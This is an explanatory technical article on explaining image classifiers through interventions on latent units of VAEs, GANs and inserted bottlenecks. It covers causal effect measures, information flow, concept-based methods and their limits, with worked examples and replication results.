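# Explaining classifier decisions through generative latent spaces and single-neuron interventions

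## What does it mean to explain a classifier by changing a latent unit?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each compute a list of numbers from the previous list. One entry in such a list is a *unit*. The final layer gives one raw score per class, called a *logit*, and a fixed formula converts logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question with a single logit $a$, the formula is $\text{sigmoid}(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which turns 0 into 0.50 and approaches 1 as $a$ grows. Training adjusts millions of weights until the probabilities are mostly right, but a person can tell almost nothing from the finished weights about which properties of a picture the output depends on. One way to find out is to change a single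 unit, recompute, and observe how both the picture and the prediction change.

The more familiar tool is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions of a picture according to their influence on the output. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard version, Grad-CAM, to a network that sorts photographs of celebrities into young and old. The map marked the chin of one man whom the network labelled young, and the area around the eyes of one woman. It doesn't show why the chin mattered, which might have been because of its stubble, its outline or the smoothness of the skin.

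*Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) points out that heat maps are especially bad at showing properties such as size and colour, and that they can show which area to alter but not how to alter it. In handwritten digits, for example, an 8 differs from a 3 in having a pair of closed loops, but the pixels that form the loops also carry the thickness and slant of the pen stroke. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal et al., 2020) argues that a saliency map therefore cannot separate the loops from the thickness and slant. When a classifier finds no tumour in a scan, its decision rests on an absence, so there is nothing for a map to mark. For such scans, the method in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) goes beyond masking and constructs a *counterfactual image*, a slightly changed version of the input that gets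 a different output.

Bjøru and colleagues used edits of this kind to test their age classifier. Among faces without grey hair that the network labelled young, they estimated a probability of 0.318 that adding grey hair alone would change the label to old. For glasses, the probability was 0.002. The effect of grey hair was much larger for men (0.580) than for women (0.181). These results describe the classifier, which may have learned a quirk of its training photographs, and bear only indirectly on ageing. In *Introducing StylEx*, Lang and Mosseri (2022) likewise warn that their own system "explains a classifier, not reality".

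### Intervention and average causal effect

An *intervention* sets a unit to a chosen value, regardless of what its normal causes would have produced, and recomputes everything downstream. This is usually written $do(z=a)$, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Intervening differs from selecting cases where $z$ happened to equal $a$, because those cases may have other things in common.

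Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, illustrate the difference with cars and bicycles. Suppose the two usually appear together in the training pictures, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without help from the cars. Cars will then correlate with the output "bicycle", and yet erasing the cars from a picture will leave that output where it was. They also built a small version in which they controlled everything. Each picture held one bar, and the network had to tell horizontal from vertical. In the data 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Given enough training examples, the network learned to ignore colour anyway: recolouring a bar did not change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was 0. TCAV, a method that scores a concept by whether moving the network's activations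 in that concept's direction raises the class score, gave colour 1.0, the highest score possible. Goyal and colleagues put this down, with a "probably", to the correlation between colour and class. (Another network might well have leaned on the colour. The experiment only shows that a correlational score can report a dependence that isn't there.)

The standard summary of an intervention is the *average causal effect*, the mean change in the output $y$ when a unit takes one value rather than another:

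$$\text{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(z=a)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(z=b)\,]$$

The average runs over everything else that varies from picture to picture. For something that is either present or absent, $a=1$ and $b=0$ are the obvious choices. A unit with a continuous range needs a reference point, and the choice affects the answer. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) by default replaces the second term with the mean of the first over all values the unit can take, treating each as equally likely. The paper distinguishes the average effect from the *individual* causal effect, which is the change for one particular input. The individual effect is the natural choice for explaining why a particular scan got its diagnosis, while the average shows what the classifier generally responds to.

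### Latent codes and the networks that draw from them

Changing "grey hair" in a photograph means changing thousands of pixels together. A generative model makes this easier because its *generator* produces a whole image from a short list of numbers, the *latent code*. When one number in the code changes, the generator produces a new version of the image. An *encoder* does the reverse, finding a code for an existing image.

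*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which trains an encoder and a generator together. The encoder takes an image $x$ and returns a distribution over codes, $q(z|x)$, usually a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each unit of the code $z$. The generator, called the decoder in a VAE, gives $p(x|z)$, the probability of an image given a code. The *prior*, $p(z)$, is the distribution over codes before any image is seen. Under it, the units of $z$ are usually independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

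Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the real images under the model. That requires summing over every code that might have produced each image, which is out of reach when the decoder is a neural network. Training therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed it, the *evidence lower bound*:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

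The first term is higher when the model reconstructs the image well. The encoder turns the image into a distribution, the model draws a code from it, and the term measures how probable the decoder makes the original image given that code. The code is drawn as $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, so that training can still adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by following gradients. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior. With normal distributions, the penalty for one unit is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. If the encoder always returns $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for a unit, the penalty is zero and the unit carries no information about the image. If it returns $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$ for an image, the penalty is about 3.8, so using the unit this way raises the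 bound only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that.

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the gap in the bound is exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the image. A divergence is never negative, so the bound always holds. A better encoder reduces the divergence and tightens the bound.

The penalty matters a good deal for interventions. Without it, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a model could encode each image in its own narrow region, far from the others, leaving a "fractured" space of codes. Changing one unit of an image's code would then produce a code that the decoder was not trained on. The penalty pulls the regions together until they overlap, so nearby codes tend to produce similar images.

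*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the other classic design, the *generative adversarial network* (GAN). A GAN trains a generator against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. In theory, training ends with the generator reproducing the data distribution and the discriminator doing no better than chance. The basic design has no encoder, so editing a real photograph requires adding one.

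### A worked example with two units

Suppose a toy generator has two independent standard normal units, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and its "image" is the pair $x = (z_1, z_2)$. The classifier returns the probability $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1)$.

Setting $z_1$ to 0 gives a probability of 0.50. Setting it to 1 raises the logit to 2 and the probability to 0.88. This increase of 0.38 is the same for every value of $z_2$, so the individual and average causal effects are equal here. Changing $z_2$ from 0 to 1, or to 100, changes the image but not the probability. The explanation of this classifier is that its output depends on $z_1$ and not on $z_2$.

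Now suppose the two units had a correlation of 0.9 instead of being independent. The classifier would give pictures with $z_2$ near 1 an average probability of about 0.83, against 0.50 for pictures with $z_2$ near 0. Anyone who only observed the classifier would conclude that $z_2$ mattered a lot, even though its causal effect would still be zero.

A unit's apparent importance also depends on whether its effect is measured in probability or in logits. Moving $z_1$ from 1 to 2 raises the logit by 2, as before, but raises the probability by only 0.10, from 0.88 to 0.98. A probability close to 1 can't rise much further, so a unit that matters can look unimportant on confident predictions. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang and colleagues therefore score units by their mean effect on the logit, and note that this mean "may be viewed as" an estimate of the average causal effect.

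Averages can also hide an effect. If the classifier is instead $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1x_2)$, moving $z_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.38 where $z_2$ is 1 and lowers it by 0.38 where $z_2$ is −1. Over all pictures these changes cancel, so the average causal effect of $z_1$ is zero even though the output depends on it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reject the average causal effect for a related reason, that it captures only shifts in the mean, and use a measure from information theory instead.

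The original example favors the method because one of the generator's axes happens to line up with what the classifier measures. A generator with rotated axes could produce exactly the same range of images without that alignment.

### What the generator buys, and what it costs

The main reason not to edit pixels directly is that very few combinations of pixel values look like a photograph. If a patch of a picture is greyed out, the classifier receives an input unlike those in its training set, and its response may reveal little about ordinary pictures. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) raises this objection to methods that overwrite regions with a neutral value, and proposes filling them with plausible content from a generative model instead. Searching freely over pixels for a change that flips the label also readily produces *adversarial examples*, slight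 alterations that change the class but mean nothing to a human viewer. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give an example from lending, where it doesn't help to tell an applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if the number of late payments had been negative.

A well-trained generator keeps edits close to realistic images. But the explanation then depends on a second neural network, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues concede that theirs is itself hard to understand.

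That second network may leave out what the classifier uses. A GAN trained on retinal photographs without the classifier may not reproduce the small lesions on which a diagnosis depends, and changing its units will then not reveal them. The network may also change more than intended. Goyal and colleagues warn that a VAE can learn the correlations an intervention should break, and add cars to a picture when asked for bicycles. Bjøru and colleagues describe a subtler case in their own work. Their generator represented age only as young or old, so changing the hair of a person near the border could also shift the apparent age slightly, and that shift might be what flipped the label. They also acknowledge that the grey-haired faces looked worse than the others, and that this may have contributed to a flipped label in one of their examples. Part of the 0.318 for grey hair may therefore be due to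 the generator.

An image that has passed through an encoder and generator differs somewhat from the original photograph even when nothing is edited, so the fair comparison for an edited image is this *re-encoded image*, not the original. The experimenter can also check the edit before using it. *CPathOGen* (2026), which generates images of stained tissue for probing pathology models, passes an image to the model under study only if the requested change can be recovered from it. These precautions don't prove that the explanation is faithful, which requires separate tests.

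### Three places to intervene

So far, the unit has been part of the generator's code. Changing it makes the generator draw a new image, which the classifier then processes like any other. This doesn't require examining or altering the classifier's internal units. The method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues needs only the classifier's class probabilities and their gradients with respect to the image.

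Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, intervene inside the classifier instead. Between two of its layers they insert an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the activations into a few coded features and then rebuilds them for the layers that follow. The coded features form a *bottleneck* because everything the later layers receive passes through them, and setting one of them shows what it contributes to the decision. Harradon and colleagues don't set the original activations because, they point out, activations in a layer vary together in complicated ways, and a combination set by hand may be one that no image could produce. Changing pixels directly raises the same problem. The rebuilt activations differ slightly from the originals, so the explanation strictly applies to the classifier with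 the autoencoder installed.

Another method leaves the classifier as it is and sets the value of one of its own *neurons*, the units in its hidden layers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) studies hidden units this way, without training an auxiliary model, so the effect on the prediction comes from the classifier alone. But changing a neuron affects only the computation that follows it, so the intervention doesn't produce a new picture to go with the new prediction. To obtain one, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, fitted a linear map from the classifier's second-to-last layer to the latent code of a large GAN. They change one neuron, send the altered activations through the map, and use the GAN to generate a picture from the result. How well that picture shows what the neuron responds to depends on the map and the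 GAN, and the altered activations may still be a combination that no real picture would cause.

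## How can a VAE learn the factors that change a classifier's output?

The toy generator with two units gave a clear explanation because one of its axes happened to line up with what the classifier measured. There is no reason to expect this from an ordinary VAE, which is trained to reconstruct its inputs and keep its code close to the prior, without using the classifier. The loops that distinguish an 8 from a 3 may therefore be spread over several units, each of which also encodes some slant or thickness. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and add a term to the VAE's training objective that rewards large effects of a few chosen units on the classifier's output.

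The VAE's latent code has two groups of units. The $K$ *causal* units $\alpha$ should change the classifier's output, and the $L$ *non-causal* units $\beta$ should carry everything else that a realistic picture needs. Nobody labels attributes in advance, so a person looks at the pictures afterwards and decides what each unit seems to control.

The assumed causal graph is short:

$$\alpha \rightarrow X \leftarrow \beta, \qquad X \rightarrow Y$$

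In the causal graph, both groups of latent units, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, cause the image $X$, and the image causes the output $Y$. Nothing causes $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and all the units are independent of one another. $Y$ is the classifier's output rather than the true class because the explanation must also cover the classifier's mistakes. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same position in the graph and differ only because training produces a generator in which $\beta$ controls aspects of the image that the classifier ignores.

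### Measuring influence as information flow

Training for influence requires a number that measures it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use *information flow*, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani defined in 2008. Set $\alpha$ to some value, let $\beta$ vary according to its prior, and record the average probability of each class, $p(y\,|\,do(\alpha))$. Repeat this for many values of $\alpha$ drawn from the prior, and average the results to get $\bar p(y)$. Information flow measures how far the individual results lie from that average:

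$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\sum_y p(y\,|\,do(\alpha)) \log \frac{p(y\,|\,do(\alpha))}{\bar p(y)}\right]$$

If $\alpha$ doesn't affect these probabilities, every logarithm is zero, so the flow is zero. The flow reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when the classes are equally common and $\alpha$ completely determines the class. For two classes, this maximum is 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). For the earlier toy classifier, $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1)$, the flow is about 0.23 nats from $z_1$ and zero from $z_2$. The flow from $z_1$ is well below 0.69 because many pictures have $x_1$ near 0, where the classifier's output is close to 0.5.

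Ordinary *mutual information*, $I(\alpha;Y)$, has the same formula with $p(y\,|\,\alpha)$ in place of $p(y\,|\,do(\alpha))$. It compares pictures in which $\alpha$ happened to take a given value, so in general it measures correlation. In this graph the two quantities are equal, and the proof is brief. Selecting pictures by their value of $\alpha$ could mislead only if those pictures also differed in something else that affects $Y$. The only other cause of the image is $\beta$, which is independent of $\alpha$, so the selected pictures have the same mix of $\beta$ as pictures in which someone set $\alpha$ by hand. Hence $p(y\,|\,do(\alpha)) = p(y\,|\,\alpha)$, and the two formulas coincide. (The formal version uses a rule of Pearl's do-calculus: delete the arrows that leave $\alpha$, check that $\alpha$ and $Y$ are then independent, and replace the intervention with an observation.)

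Mutual information can also be written as $H(Y) - H(Y|\alpha)$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The influence of $\alpha$ is then how much knowing $\alpha$ reduces uncertainty about the classifier's output $Y$.

Information flow depends on every value of $\alpha$, while the average causal effect compares only two. If a classifier responds to how far a unit is from zero in either direction, moving the unit from −1 to 1 has no average effect, but the unit's information flow is positive. Information flow still averages over $\beta$, so it doesn't solve the other problem from the toy example. With the classifier $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1x_2)$, let $z_1$ be the causal unit and $z_2$ the non-causal one. For any value of $z_1$, the classifier's output averaged over $z_2$ is exactly 0.5, so the information flow from $z_1$ is zero. It becomes positive only if $\alpha$ includes both units.

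O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyse but do not adopt a variant, $I(\alpha;Y|\beta)$, that would detect $z_1$ here. It measures the influence of $\alpha$ with $\beta$ held at a known value, and exceeds the plain version by $I(\alpha;\beta|Y)$, the dependence between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ once the output is known. They illustrate this dependence with an auction. Beauty and historical value may be independent among paintings in general, but a painting that sold and has no historical value is probably beautiful. Rewarding such interactions would suit units that represent meaningful attributes, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues don't expect learned units to do so in general.

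### The training objective

The generator $g$ should maximise

$$C(\alpha, Y) + \lambda \cdot D\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the information flow $I(\alpha;Y)$, and $D$ measures how closely the distribution of generated images matches that of the real ones. In the VAE version, $D$ is the evidence lower bound. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. If it is too small, the generator can gain influence by drawing images unlike any in the data, and if it is too large, $\alpha$ has little reason to differ from $\beta$.

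$C$ has no closed form when the generator and the classifier are neural networks, so the method estimates it by sampling. In the experiment with 3s and 8s, each training step draws 100 values of $\alpha$ and, for each of them, 25 values of $\beta$. The decoder turns the 2,500 codes into images, the classifier assigns class probabilities to each image, and averages of these probabilities give the estimate. Training then backpropagates through the classifier into the decoder, so the method needs the classifier's gradients as well as its probabilities.

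The user has to choose $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues treat realism as a constraint and maximise influence subject to it:

1. Train with non-causal units only and without the influence term. Add units until $D$ stops improving. This fixes the total number of units.
2. Convert one non-causal unit into a causal one, and raise $\lambda$ until $D$ is close to its value from step 1.
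3. Repeat step 2 until $C$ stops improving, and keep the settings from just before it levelled off.

### Two classifiers with known answers

For a simple enough classifier, we can derive what the method should find. Suppose the data are drawn from a standard normal distribution in $N$ dimensions and the classifier is $p(Y{=}1|x) = \Phi(a^Tx)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, an S-shaped curve similar to the sigmoid. The output changes only along the vector $a$, the *normal* to the decision boundary. The generator is linear, $x = w_\alpha\alpha + W_\beta\beta + \varepsilon$, with one causal unit $\alpha$, $N-1$ non-causal units $\beta$, and noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\gamma$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that for any $\lambda > 0$, the best generator has $w_\alpha$ parallel to $a$ and every column of $W_\beta$ perpendicular to it.

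The reason is visible in the probability that results from fixing $\alpha$ and averaging over the rest:

$$p(Y{=}1\,|\,\alpha) = \Phi\left(\frac{\alpha\,\langle a, w_\alpha\rangle}{\sqrt{1 + \|W_\beta^T a\|^2 + \gamma\|a\|^2}}\right)$$

Uncertainty about $Y$ is lowest when the fraction is far from zero. For columns of a fixed length, the numerator is largest when $w_\alpha$ points along $a$, and the denominator is smallest when $\beta$ has no component along $a$. The overall uncertainty $H(Y)$ is $\log 2$ for any directions, so it doesn't affect the choice. Perpendicular directions also reproduce the data best. The same generator is therefore best for both influence and realism, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

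This solves the problem of the rotated toy generator only for $\alpha$, and only up to sign. The non-causal units can still rotate freely among themselves.

With an "and" classifier, the generator that maximises influence differs from the one that maximises realism. The classifier's output is $\sigma(a_1^Tx)\cdot\sigma(a_2^Tx)$ in two dimensions, which is high only when $x$ lies on the positive side of two perpendicular boundaries. Both units are now causal, so $K=2$ and $L=0$. If $a_1$ points right and $a_2$ points up, the output changes most along the diagonal between them, so maximising influence alone would turn both units to 45°. The generator could then only produce points near one line, while the data fill the plane, so perpendicular units give more realism. In simulations, the two directions move apart from 45° as $\lambda$ grows, and no value of $\lambda$ maximises both influence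 and realism.

When there is more than one causal unit, the influence term can separate $\alpha$ as a group from $\beta$, but it can't determine which factor each causal unit represents. Rotating the axes of any two causal units together, and adjusting the decoder to match, doesn't change $I(\alpha;Y)$ because the normal prior is the same after rotation. Any preference for particular axes has to come from other parts of the training, such as the encoder's separate treatment of each unit, and unsupervised training has no general way to find the right axes.

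### Digits and clothes

The main demonstration uses MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to separate 3s from 8s, which it did with 99.6% accuracy on test images, and then trained the VAE with $K=1$, $L=7$ and $\lambda=0.05$. Moving $\alpha$ opened or closed the loops and changed the label, but left the slant and thickness of the stroke alone. Moving any of the seven $\beta$ units changed the style but not the label. With a second classifier, which separated 1s, 4s and 9s, raising the first of two causal units gradually extended the left branch of a 4 until it closed into the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed the same.

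They tested this quantitatively on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using a classifier that separates T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2% accuracy. They set $K=2$, $L=4$ and again $\lambda=0.05$. Information flow was large from the two causal units and small from the four others. They then encoded each validation image, replaced one unit with a random draw from the prior, decoded the result and measured the classifier's accuracy. For comparison, they also measured accuracy on re-encoded images. Randomising a causal unit lowered accuracy substantially, while randomising a non-causal one had a negligible effect.

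The two causal units together had an information flow of 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. At most 0.07 nats (0.1 bits) of uncertainty about the label remains once $\alpha$ is known. The error rate of the best guess is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so someone who knew only $\alpha$ could predict the label with less than 5% error. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the causal units explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour.

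That conclusion is too broad because the calculation draws $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the prior, so the 95% applies to generated images, not photographs of clothes. In the paper's test of smaller generators, with 8 filters per layer instead of 64, the first causal unit still changed the label and the first non-causal unit still didn't, but the generated images only weakly resembled the training images. A generator can therefore separate causal from non-causal factors well and still represent the data poorly. The user may also train the VAE on different images from those used to train the classifier, and the explanation then covers only the variation in the VAE's training images.

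Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce these results in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*. The published code did not run, so they rewrote the method from the paper's description. They obtained comparable results for all three classifiers and again found that the causal units were separate from the non-causal ones. They also measured information flow and accuracy for the digits, since the original paper had reported those measurements only for clothes.

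The procedure for choosing the settings was harder to reproduce. The paper doesn't define when a quantity "plateaus" or "approaches" a value, and the code did not include the procedure. Verhoeven and colleagues supplied their own definitions, such as counting a value within 5% as close. For the 3s and 8s, they arrived at $K=1$, $L=9$ and $\lambda=0.001$, instead of the original $L=7$ and $\lambda=0.05$. The results were not significantly different, which suggests the method is robust on this task, though with two digits and one causal unit the task is about as easy as it could be.

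Training time was a bigger concern. The VAE for 3s and 8s took 34 minutes to train with the influence term and 5 minutes without it, while the classifier took about one minute. Verhoeven and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier of film reviews. Training a text VAE alone took more than five hours, so they trained it first and tried to add the influence term afterwards. Influence never improved for more than three passes through the data, and the units did not separate. This failure doesn't show that the idea can't work for text, because text VAEs are notoriously hard to train and this one skipped the joint training that the method calls for. Still, Verhoeven and colleagues doubt that the method in its current form will work beyond small datasets and simple classifiers.

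### Starting from labelled concepts

Goyal and colleagues instead choose a human concept first and then measure its *causal concept effect*, the average change in the classifier's output caused by the concept being present rather than absent. This effect depends on the process that produces the images as well as on the classifier. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier of doctors, one would ideally replace each man in a picture with a woman in the same clothes and position. Doing that to real photographs is difficult, so they use a *conditional* VAE, whose decoder receives the concept label and the class label as well as the latent code. Every training image must be labelled for the concept.

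A VAE can be used in two ways to estimate a concept's effect on a classifier's output. The decoder-only method draws a random code, generates one image with the concept and one without, and compares the classifier's outputs. The encoder–decoder method starts from a real image, encodes it, flips the concept and decodes the result, so it can also explain the classifier's outputs for individual images. One gender classifier was trained on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one woman with glasses, removing them lowered the classifier's probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40.

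The paper's main strength is that the true effect is known in several datasets, because Goyal and colleagues built the images and could change the concept directly. One dataset is the coloured bars described earlier, and another has an object pasted onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. The table gives the effect of the concept (colour or the object) when it is weakly and strongly tied to the class. "No intervention" is the plain difference in average output between images that have the concept and images that don't.

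| Images | Concept's share in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder–decoder | No intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The classifier ignored colour when 90% of the horizontal bars were red but relied on it when 99% were, and the decoder-only estimate of that reliance was almost exactly right. The encoder–decoder estimate was about half the true effect in both strongly biased cases, possibly because the code of a real image retains some information about its original colour or object, so flipping the label only partly changes the picture. The table makes TCAV look worse than it should, because TCAV measures how often a step towards the concept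 raises the class score, not by how much.

Faces have no known true effect, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates for blond hair with those from a second generator, StarGAN, and found them close. This is weaker evidence than the results on the bars, because both generators learned from the same biased photographs.

They also propose two checks for cases where the correct answer isn't known. The first treats the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. The second uses a random label as the concept, which should have no effect. On coloured digits, the first check gave an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and the second gave 0.003. An estimate that fails either check is probably badly wrong, but one that passes both can still be wrong.

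Labels make the explanation easier to interpret, since nobody has to guess what a unit means, but they restrict the search to concepts that someone thought to label. If a classifier of skin lesions relies on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, a method that uses labels will find it only if someone suspected rulers and labelled them. The method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues can in principle discover such a cue without labels, but someone must then recognise it in the pictures.

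### Switches instead of sliders

Recognising what a unit does becomes harder with more classes. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) applied the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues to a classifier of the letters A to F, using ten units, three of them causal. The most influential unit changed the bottom, middle and right strokes together. Lowering it turned one D into a B and another D into a C. The unit clearly influences the classifier, but its effect would be hard to describe. We would expect this if the influence term can't determine the axes within $\alpha$.

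Tran and colleagues want explanations of a different form, such as "this is an E because it has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke and no right stroke". They replace each causal unit with a binary switch $\gamma_i$, which determines whether a component is present, and a continuous value $v_i$, which determines its form, such as the length of a stroke. The decoder receives the product $\gamma_i v_i$, along with some global units for properties like slant. The value $v_i$ is always at least 0.5, so a component that is switched on can't be confused with one that is off. Only the switches enter the influence term, so training does not reward making stroke length one of the factors that change the label.

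A switch can have a large effect on the classifier's output without explaining its decisions. In one run on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, for example, a switch replaced every 4, 7 and 9 with a 1. Tran and colleagues therefore penalize switches that change many pixels or that both add and remove ink, since users would find these harder to interpret. With these penalties, the method found that the top stroke separates a 7 from a 1. For the letters, it found three switches, which control the bottom, right and middle strokes. Removing the bottom stroke of an E gave an F, removing the middle stroke gave a C, and adding a right stroke gave a B.

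The result is much easier to read, but part of the clarity comes from the penalties. A rule about adding or removing ink suits letters because they are made of strokes, but a tumour's texture or a person's age may not break down into parts that are present or absent.

Tran and colleagues also drop the assumption that the causal factors are independent. For example, among the letters A to F, the two without a middle stroke, C and D, both have a bottom stroke, while only half of the other four do. An independent prior gives weight to combinations that hardly occur in the data, and influence measured on those combinations may not carry over to real letters. They estimate how often each combination occurs by averaging the encoder's output over the dataset. In ten runs on digits, training with the independent prior sometimes produced factors with high mutual information, but switching those factors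 rarely changed the label of an actual image. With the estimated prior, mutual information agreed better with how often switching changed the label.

Mutual information still equals information flow here, because the switches as a group are independent of the continuous units. The equality holds for setting all the switches together but can fail for a single switch, because letters with a middle stroke also differ from those without one in their other strokes. The estimated prior describes only which components occur together, not whether one causes another.

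### What "causal" covers

The causal claim is sound within the system made of the generator and the classifier, because any change in the output after someone sets $\alpha$ is an effect of that setting. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling decisions. The inference from "this unit changes the output" to "this attribute of the person or object changes the output" is doubtful, because it requires the unit to correspond to the attribute, and independent units are badly suited to attributes that depend on each other.

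Suppose that age and greyness of hair are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, and that a classifier responds only to greyness. The VAE has one causal unit, $\alpha$, and one non-causal unit, $\beta$. $\alpha$ has the most influence on the classifier's output when it equals greyness. But the generator must also reproduce the correlation in the data, so it has to set age to $0.9\alpha + 0.44\beta$. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 then raises greyness by 1 and age by 0.9. A viewer sees hair become greyer and faces more wrinkled as the label changes, and may well conclude that the classifier uses wrinkles. The only evidence against this is that changing $\beta$ also changes the wrinkles but doesn't affect the label.

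Modelling the dependence between attributes explicitly requires a causal model, which Bjøru and colleagues place in front of the generator. Each attribute is a function of the attributes that cause it and its own noise term. The causal model passes attribute values to the generator, which edits the photograph to match, and the classifier labels the result. In their model for the age classifier, being young or old affects whether a person has grey hair and wears glasses. The intervention $do(\text{Young}=0)$ therefore makes the face look older and also raises the probability of grey hair and glasses.

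To explain the label of one photograph, they infer what they can about the noise terms from the person's actual attributes, set Young to 0, and work out the probability of each resulting combination of hair and glasses. Then they generate an image for each combination and add up the probabilities of those that the classifier labels old. One woman with neither grey hair nor glasses, whom the classifier had labelled young, shows how this works. Four images were possible:

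- With an older face alone, the classifier still labelled her young.
- With an older face and grey hair, glasses or both, it labelled her old.

The probability that $do(\text{Young}=0)$ would change her label is thus the probability that being old would have given her grey hair or glasses, which is 0.121 under the model. If the concepts were independent, her hair and lack of glasses would not change, and the probability would be 0.0.

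Both numbers are correct because they measure different things. The 0.0 means that an older face alone doesn't change the classifier's decision about this woman, which helps identify the visual cues it uses. The 0.121 measures how the classifier would have treated her if she had been old. Methods with independent units can measure only the first kind of effect, and only if a unit isolates the face from the hair.

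The dependence between concepts matters more in some cases than in others. Bjøru and colleagues estimate the effect of $do(\text{Young}=0)$ at 0.972 across everyone the classifier labelled young, compared with 0.966 if the concepts were independent. The gap is wider for a second classifier, which rates attractiveness. Among young women without makeup whom it rated unattractive, adding makeup would change the rating with a probability of 0.410, compared with 0.353 if the concepts were independent. In the causal model, makeup also affects whether the nose looks pointed and the eyebrows arched.

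Data alone can't determine these numbers, because different functions can fit the same observations and the same graph but give different answers about what would have happened to a particular person. Bjøru and colleagues therefore also compute the range that covers every compatible set of functions, which is 0.121 to 0.138 for the woman in the example and 0.401 to 0.442 for makeup. These ranges are narrow, but they assume that the graph is correct. Bjøru and colleagues used a large language model to help decide which way the arrows should point, and they made age and gender independent although the two are correlated in the photographs. They also concede that an arrow from gender to smiling may reflect how the photographs were selected. If an arrow is missing or points the wrong way, the true value can lie outside the range.

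## What does changing one unit in a bottleneck show?

The generators in the previous section are separate from the classifier. When the latent code is inside the classifier, as with the autoencoder that Harradon and colleagues inserted between two layers, changing a unit changes the prediction without producing a new picture. To learn what the unit means, one must either have another network draw it or tie the unit to a named concept during training.

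### Flipping the bits of a hidden layer

Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, use a second network to draw the result. Each of their classifiers judges one attribute of the celebrity photographs in the CelebA dataset, such as whether the person is smiling. After the last hidden layer they insert a VAE whose code consists of bits instead of continuous values. An explanation takes five steps:

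1. The classifier processes a photograph up to its last hidden layer, which gives a list of activations $\phi$.
2. The encoder turns $\phi$ into bits, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from them as $\phi'$.
3. The experimenter flips bits, and the decoder turns the altered code into new activations $\psi$.
4. The classifier's final layer computes a new prediction from $\psi$.
5. A separate drawing network turns $\phi'$ and $\psi$ into two pictures for a person to compare.

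The classifier never processes these pictures, so a badly drawn face can't distort the new prediction the way it could when the classifier's input was a generated image. It can still mislead the person looking at it.

Nobody labels the bits in advance. Gat and colleagues train the VAE first, then freeze it and train the drawing network to reproduce the original photograph from $\phi'$. If they trained both together, the bits might record details that help with drawing but have little to do with the classifier's layer.

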